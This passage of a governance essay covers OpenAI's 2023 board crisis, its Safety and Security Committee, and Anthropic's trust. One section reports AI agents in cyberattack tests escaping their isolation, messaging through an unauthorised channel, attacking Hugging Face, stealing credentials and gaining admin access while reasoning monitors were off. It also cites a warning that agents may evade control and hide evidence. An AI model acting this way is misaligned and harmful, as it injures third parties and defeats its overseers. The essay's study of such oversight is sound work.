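That majority could easily have disappeared. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Without Toner, the three executives would have had three votes out of five. The writer Gwern, quoted that week in Willison (2023), argued that Altman could have used that majority to appoint friendly directors, and that this was why the board had been unable to agree on filling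 its vacancies. Gwern was right about the votes but was guessing at motives.

### What the directors learned late

The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples at the time, but the directors have since given several.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about it.

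Other examples come from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft, OpenAI's main business partner, had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing the mandatory safety review. Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it only when an employee pulled her aside after the meeting. The directors also discovered that Altman had once promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to. Nobody had told the board about this promise, which gave the two men an informal version of its power to dismiss the chief executive. All three men confirmed the promise, though Brockman called it informal.

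The evidence about another safety review is less clear. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had told the outside directors about what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

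None of this breached a published safety commitment. OpenAI had no safety framework until December 2023, a month after the dismissal. It had made at least one promise specific enough to break. Earlier in 2023, it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team doing that research told the *New Yorker* that the real share was between 1% and 2%. But there is no sign that the board dismissed Altman over this pledge.

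The directors were trying to enforce a more basic requirement, that the chief executive tell them the truth. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (quoted in The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors with such doubts cannot enforce any safety commitment, because they cannot rely on a report that staff have completed the tests. If a British executive director had deliberately misled the board in this way, the Costa ruling would now make that conduct hard to defend, however good the motives.

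### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others also left, including the director of research. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to "Mira and their team", according to O'Brien (2023).

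By Saturday 18 November, Altman had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. His phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. Around this time, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible in principle for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company.

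That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks were very short, and he believed they ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday 19 November, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and announced that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Meanwhile, D'Angelo was looking for a compromise. Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that his proposed arrangement would not work.

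On Monday 20 November, Nadella was offering jobs at Microsoft to everyone at OpenAI. Employees wrote to the board threatening to accept, and Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and he testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. Field puts the number at more than 750. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* records that even Shear, whom the directors had just chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

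On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, but neither got his board seat back immediately. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The directors who left had made an investigation a condition of leaving, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

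Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied computing power for its models, but it had no vote on the board. Its leverage came from its offer to hire OpenAI's employees. A threat of mass resignation is normally weak because hundreds of people would have to find work at once, and AI researchers also need enormous amounts of computing power. Microsoft could provide both the jobs and the computing power. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

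### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, which included some points in favor of Sam Altman and some in favor of the directors who had removed him.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems in the management team and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

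According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley answered in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The two positions are compatible, because the directors had not concluded that a particular model was dangerous but doubted that they would find out if one were.

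The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. It also added three directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest.

OpenAI never published a full report, and Farrow says WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. Altman told the *New Yorker* he believed every director who joined after his return had received a briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If that person is right, some directors now responsible for supervising Altman don't know what the investigators learned about him.

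### What the testimony changed

The testimony shows that much of the case against Altman came from his senior colleagues. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most, and perhaps all, of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he thought that if Altman heard of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

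The testimony also shows that the directors checked little of this. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. He had suggested witnesses, but could not recall any discussion with the other directors about approaching them. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me". He still thought secondhand knowledge was useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

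Murati was important to both the dismissal and its failure. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. But Murati described her complaints as "completely management related", and after the dismissal she did not tell her staff that she had contributed to it. According to Toner, Murati held back to see which side would win, without realising that her choice could decide the outcome. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

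Both women had reasons to present their own conduct favourably, and Musk's lawyers chose much of the evidence to damage Altman. The trial did not decide who was right about Altman's dismissal. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Could the directors have won?

A pessimist would say that outside directors can't beat a company's staff and its main funder when the two are united. The OpenAI board had as much legal authority as any board could want. After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, four directors remained, so the three outsiders still had a majority when Sutskever changed sides. They lost anyway, because the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. The directors also faced personal pressure. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI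 board members replaced*, reported that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

The other explanation is that this particular board prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. They appointed an interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. They did not know how the staff felt. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Then they accused a popular leader of dishonesty and gave no examples, which left his allies to explain the dismissal.

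The directors had good reason to keep their plan secret before the vote. They needed every vote they had, and if Altman had heard of the plan, he might have talked Sutskever out of it. That does not explain their silence afterwards. They may have feared lawsuits or wanted to protect their sources, but by Sunday they were asking 770 employees to accept their chief executive's removal on trust.

Bad preparation probably explains why the board collapsed so quickly and completely. A documented case, a committed successor and a frank letter to staff on the first day might have kept a few hundred employees neutral. Microsoft had also been willing at first to work with Murati. Whether better preparation would have been enough is much less certain, because Altman would still have had Nadella's support and the employees would have had shares to sell.

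The episode is also weaker evidence about safety commitments than it looks. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone who works for them. Postponing one model by a month does not, and it is hard to imagine 700 people resigning over it. But the OpenAI directors had no established way to postpone a model. (The company has since given a board committee the power to halt releases.)

### Would British practice have helped?

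Under the UK code, a senior independent director would have led OpenAI's outside directors. That director would have been the obvious person to bring the other non-executives together and speak to investors, because the chair was an executive and a close ally of Altman, and Sutskever had written a critical memo about the chair too.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so in practice talking to shareholders would have meant talking to Microsoft and the other backers of the for-profit business. A call to Nadella the night before the vote might have warned the directors of the opposition they would face, but Altman might also have heard about it within the hour. Regular conversations during the year after ChatGPT's launch would have been more useful. Investors would then have heard about the board's concerns from a director before they had to choose between the directors and Altman. They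 might still have chosen Altman, who had just given them the most successful product in the industry.

Two routine provisions of the code would probably have helped more. Under the code, boards should maintain succession plans for senior management, whereas OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days. Boards should also have a way of hearing from the workforce, such as a non-executive director assigned to the task. A director who had spent time with OpenAI's staff would probably have expected them to care about the chief executive's removal.

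### The five conditions in November 2023

The directors met only some of the conditions for enforcement. They had no safety framework to enforce, so it did not matter who could rewrite one. Their information was poor and improved only when two executives decided to share what they had. The board had to approve the choice of chief executive but not the release of a model, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT without asking for the directors' consent or even telling all of them.

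The non-executive directors had enough votes to remove Altman, although at first they needed one from an executive. On paper, they were also well protected from removal once he had gone. A nonprofit has no owners, so neither Microsoft nor any other investor could vote them out. Toner and McCauley still gave up their seats rather than govern a company that almost all of its employees were threatening to leave.

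## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2025

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's directors gained a way to delay a model's release through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors who oversee safety across the company. The committee began as an advisory body that included Altman. OpenAI has since promised two state governments that it will keep the committee and its powers.

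### From an advisory group to an independent committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its original members were four directors, including CEO Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing.

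In August the board recruited Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety and model robustness (OpenAI, 2024). The next month he became chair of a smaller committee with no executives. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman seems to have left the committee because of concerns about conflicts of interest, Fortune (2024) reported.

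The new committee could do more than advise. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. It would also approve a new framework with criteria for launching models. But the board had granted these powers by its own written consent and could have withdrawn them the same way.

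### The promises to Delaware and California

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, supervise charities in their states and could object. After long negotiations OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a list of commitments, most of them the same in both states.

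The committee's main power is in the eleventh point of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore stop a release without first showing that anyone has broken the framework. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

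OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

Kolter remained the committee's chair. The chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on OpenAI Group's, but he can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information that the Group's directors regularly get, and any additional information they get about safety.

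On safety and security, OpenAI Group's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than the one for directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation. If postponing a model for a month would cost OpenAI a billion dollars, the directors must ignore that loss. But they can still consider whether the delay would help a less careful rival, because that affects humanity as well as shareholders. A chief executive who wants to launch can usually make an argument like this, so the rule probably changes fewer decisions than its wording suggests.

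These promises are harder to withdraw than a board's written consent. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court decides any dispute about it. The Foundation must also notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority. An outvoted member of the SSC could therefore turn to an official outside the company who has a legal interest in the committee's powers, somewhat as a bank director can turn to a regulator. However, the agreement provides for Bonta's office to meet regularly with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee and with senior company staff, but doesn't provide for meetings with the SSC.

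Outsiders also can't see exactly what the committee may do. Its authority comes partly from a board document of 15 September 2024 that was not public when Not For Private Gain published its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). This campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee had opposed the restructuring. It regretted the outcome but thought it much better than the original proposal, mainly because of the committee's veto and the mission-only rule. In a follow-up, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract containing the approval right, not even whether it was still in force.

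### Two boards with mostly the same directors

In June 2026 the Foundation's eight directors were Altman and seven others whom OpenAI considers independent. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the boards overlap partly "to avoid fragmented governance".

This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans directly, and the mission-only rule gives them the same duty in both roles on safety matters.

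However, the Foundation's control over the company consists largely of the power to choose and replace its directors. To replace a board that had neglected safety, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote themselves off it. They also have to recognise when a business question becomes a safety question, because shareholders' interests count only in business questions. Choosing a launch date plainly involves both. The directors get annual training on these duties, partly from OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

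The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. After the restructuring it held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. Nobody owns the Foundation, but more money would pay for more grants, which a director could sincerely think was good for humanity.

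The overlap grew in July 2026, when two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. According to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI was then considering a stock-market listing as soon as 2027. Not For Private Gain points out that both men's companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The British code treats a material business relationship as a warning sign, but OpenAI Group's board decides for itself whether a relationship compromises a director's judgement.

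### Paul Christiano and the second seat

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the SSC, and the Foundation made him only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group.

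The appointment satisfies the Delaware promise that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Whether it satisfies the California promise is less clear, because that promise refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone who is a director when the year ends, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI wrote on its structure page that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which sounds like a plan to move an existing director.

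The difference has a small practical effect. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people who sit on both boards, while adding Christiano left it the same. The eight earlier directors and the three who joined in 2026 make a Foundation board of eleven, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

But a transferred director would probably have known less about the technology. Two of the SSC's members have spent years researching AI safety and can question a test result themselves, unlike the generalists who oversaw risk at HBOS.

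Christiano explained his decision in a blog post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks that AI could take over all the work of improving AI within several months to several years, and that progress might then become extremely fast. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to evade human control and hide the evidence. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he warned that these figures were subjective.

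He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

His appointment proves little yet by that standard. But he named slowing development as a step a developer can take on its own, so OpenAI's executives have reason to expect that he might ask for it.

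### The delays Kolter described in court

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript, found this encouraging but lacked details about when and why the committee had acted.

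Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It is also consistent with the Israeli board minutes, in which directors requested information far more often than they rejected proposals. At OpenAI, such requests seem to have changed the timing of releases.

Kolter's account of the two requests to delay releases is weaker evidence that the committee can enforce a safety commitment. Executives may have been planning to release a model in breach of the framework, or they may have been a week away from finishing a test that everyone wanted. If nobody pushed back, perhaps the executives accept the committee's authority, or perhaps the delays mattered little to them. The committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, so both requests may predate the agreements with Delaware and California. Kolter also had a reason to present the committee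 as active in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which act on their own over many steps, in computer environments it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. The agents found ways around this isolation. About 1,200 exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

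Over one weekend, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
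|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents are communicating on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices such messages that month but does not understand their significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders link suspicious activity to the tests, but advise that there is no need to stop them. |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
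| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Some employees had seen warning signs much earlier. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone passed these on to the SSC, or whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

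The committee's best-known power, halting releases, was of little use here because the agents did their damage during internal tests. Employees decided in June that the tests could continue and in July that they could restart. The mission-only rule covers only directors, and an engineer choosing between safety and a deadline has no equivalent legal duty.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August, as it explained before launching Astra. It also restricted how staff could run its most advanced models in research. OpenAI said these security measures came at "great cost" and delayed research. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI expanded the safety tests for Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security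 requirements.

The SSC may have required some of this, or the executives may have chosen all of it, in which case none of it was enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", but that statement does not show what the committee required.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with much stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The SSC makes the final decision on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch reporting. The committee therefore presumably approved Astra, or at least chose not to stop it. That may well have been the right decision, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, so outsiders could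 not judge his reasons.

### Whether the committee can stop a test

An incident like this makes the wording of the California agreement more important. In point 9, the parties gave the SSC oversight of safety in "model development and deployment", but in point 11 the strongest measure they named was halting a "release". Development includes training and internal testing, which can go on for months before a company decides to release anything.

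On a narrow reading, "up to and including" makes halting a release the most the committee can do, so it could criticise a dangerous test but not stop it. On a broader reading, it could also suspend a test, because that is a milder measure than blocking a finished product. The approval right supports the broader reading, because it covers the company's actions on safety in development as well as deployment. But the parties restricted that right to what was "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had described in 2024 was mainly about reviewing launches.

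The broader reading is probably better, because it would be strange to give a committee approval over safety during development but no power to withhold that approval. The unpublished contract might settle the question.

Even on the broader reading, a right of approval helps only when someone asks for approval. Executives can bring a launch to the committee because it is a single event, but training and testing are continuous, and part-time directors cannot approve every run.

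The committee could instead approve the conditions for testing. For example, it could require working monitors for every cyberattack test and require staff to tell the chair within a day if an agent escapes. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests in this incident. Under such a rule, the committee would have had a clear breach to act on, and it might have heard about the problem in May or June. The rule would fit naturally in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since that framework covers models the company uses internally. Not For Private Gain notes that the newer Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company.

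### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He also sued the Foundation, which is supposed to supervise it. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

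Before the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson called the attack "unprecedented" in July and promised a technical report, which the company published in August. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions could be true. The attack may have been the first on this scale, but one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain.

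The allegation with the most bearing on the SSC is Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If he is right, a state government with legal powers to demand documents could not get a full list of incidents. The SSC ought to have that list, and any director who lacks it should ask for it. Kolter receives the same information as OpenAI Group's directors, but executives decide much of what reaches them.

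In the state's lawsuit against the Foundation, Bonta also quotes a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The sentence matches one in the statement that Christiano, a Foundation director, made on joining the board.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Directors can also learn about problems directly from staff, as Tasha McCauley did before the 2023 crisis. When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, it promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams.

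In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

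The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak believed the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

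A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, but the public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI had them. Other employees' beliefs about the dismissals may matter more for the SSC. A researcher who believes OpenAI dismissed three colleagues for something similar may not tell anyone outside their own team, including Kolter, about a test they think is unsafe. The committee could reduce this fear by inviting staff to contact its members directly and by examining the evidence for the dismissals itself. The whistleblower hotline the board set up in 2024 is useful only if employees trust it.

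The committee would also need staff to investigate what it heard. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This reasonably describes where the researchers work, but it is worrying if the Foundation's chair thinks it also describes who is responsible for oversight.

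The SSC may also have lost a source of expertise inside the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The Foundation could fix much of this without a new law. Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, including access to research and models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this provision to ask for a few full-time investigators who report to Kolter and have access to the company's incident records.

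### Standards, votes and seats

The SSC is strongest on the third of the five conditions, a decision that must pass the board, at least for releases. It reviews major models before release and can refuse to approve them. Boeing's board did not reserve such a decision for itself on the finished 737 MAX, and OpenAI's board had none on ChatGPT. The SSC is much weaker on information, especially about what happens before a model is ready to launch.

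Executives have kept considerable influence over the commitments themselves. In 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC would approve its framework for launches, but under the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework the committee only oversees changes. This matters less than it would at other developers, because the committee can halt a model even if it meets every threshold, so executives cannot avoid a veto by lowering the thresholds.

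OpenAI's safety commitments can still leave the committee without a clear standard. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical before it had updated the Preparedness Framework with safeguards for that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising the safeguards when it needed them. A director could still have voted against Astra, but would have had to argue from their own judgement instead of pointing to a safeguard the company had promised but not delivered.

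It is also uncertain whether the committee would have the votes to halt a release. If the rest of the committee has not changed since 2024, Kolter and Christiano are two of its five members, and the other three, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Assuming that the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to vote with them to halt a release. On the full Foundation board, they hold only two of eleven votes.

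Investors cannot remove either man, because the Foundation has no shareholders and neither man sits on OpenAI Group's board. Directors who do sit on that board are slightly more exposed. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI Group's shareholders can remove a director with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to agree, so removal is unlikely unless later share sales shrink that stake.

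Kolter and Christiano have more to fear from the Foundation's other directors, who could presumably vote to change the committee's membership. The Foundation has to warn Bonta before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but replacing a member doesn't change that authority. A majority of directors might therefore be able to make the committee more cooperative without notifying him.

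## Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors. No trustee sits on the board, so the trustees can remove a director without putting their own positions at risk. At OpenAI, most of the people who could replace the company's directors are those directors themselves.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It also gave its seven founders a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. Two of those founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are the people a non-executive director would have to overrule.

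### The trustees

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it called it "an experiment" and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees, and trustees have elected their own successors since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the four people serving in late October, when one place was vacant:

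- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

None of the current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. One of the original trustees was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Safety expertise matters less for the trustees than for a committee that reviews models, because their main job is to pick directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. But the trustees also have to decide whether to keep a director who has fought the executives over a test result,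 which is hard to do well without some idea of who was right.

Under the final prospectus Anthropic gave investors, the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). They must give advance notice of candidates to the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive. This lets her argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, though it doesn't give her a veto. Because terms are short, a trustee who annoys the others can lose their seat within a year.

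The trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic" and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of Bernanke's appointment. But they can have other reasons to please the company. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the executives while he was a trustee. But other trustees now know that such a job is possible, and a rule making them wait a year or two before taking one would be a very small burden on Anthropic.

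Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### What the trustees can do

The trust owns one share of a special class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, this share "generally" lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. It carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder business.

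The trustees therefore influence a model release mainly through the people they put on the board. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected them to deal with long-range problems, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The company's safety policy has since given them one direct power, to approve or refuse risk reports that rest heavily on marginal risk.

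Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business or its organisation. The pseudonymous writer loops, who read the company's charter in October, gives two examples in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026): a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Once notified, the trustees could ask their directors to oppose the plan. "Transfer" probably means handing the model itself to somebody else, in which case Anthropic could start selling access to a new version of Claude without notifying the trustees. Kahn reports that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks, but the leaders can reject the advice.

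The charter, which covers the Class T share, was already public before the share offering. But in early October, shortly before the offering, the agreement that governs the trust was still private, according to loops, and so was a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed, which might require it to elect particular kinds of directors. The prospectus has since made public how trustees are chosen.

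The trust is also a "purpose trust", which means the trustees manage it to achieve a goal and not to benefit particular people. The goal is Anthropic's own mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In an ordinary trust, a beneficiary can complain to a court if the trustees neglect their work, but a member of the public who thinks these trustees are neglecting the mission isn't a beneficiary in that sense.

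### How the founders can have 50.1% of the votes and not control the board

Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's directors, and the trust alone elects the other four.

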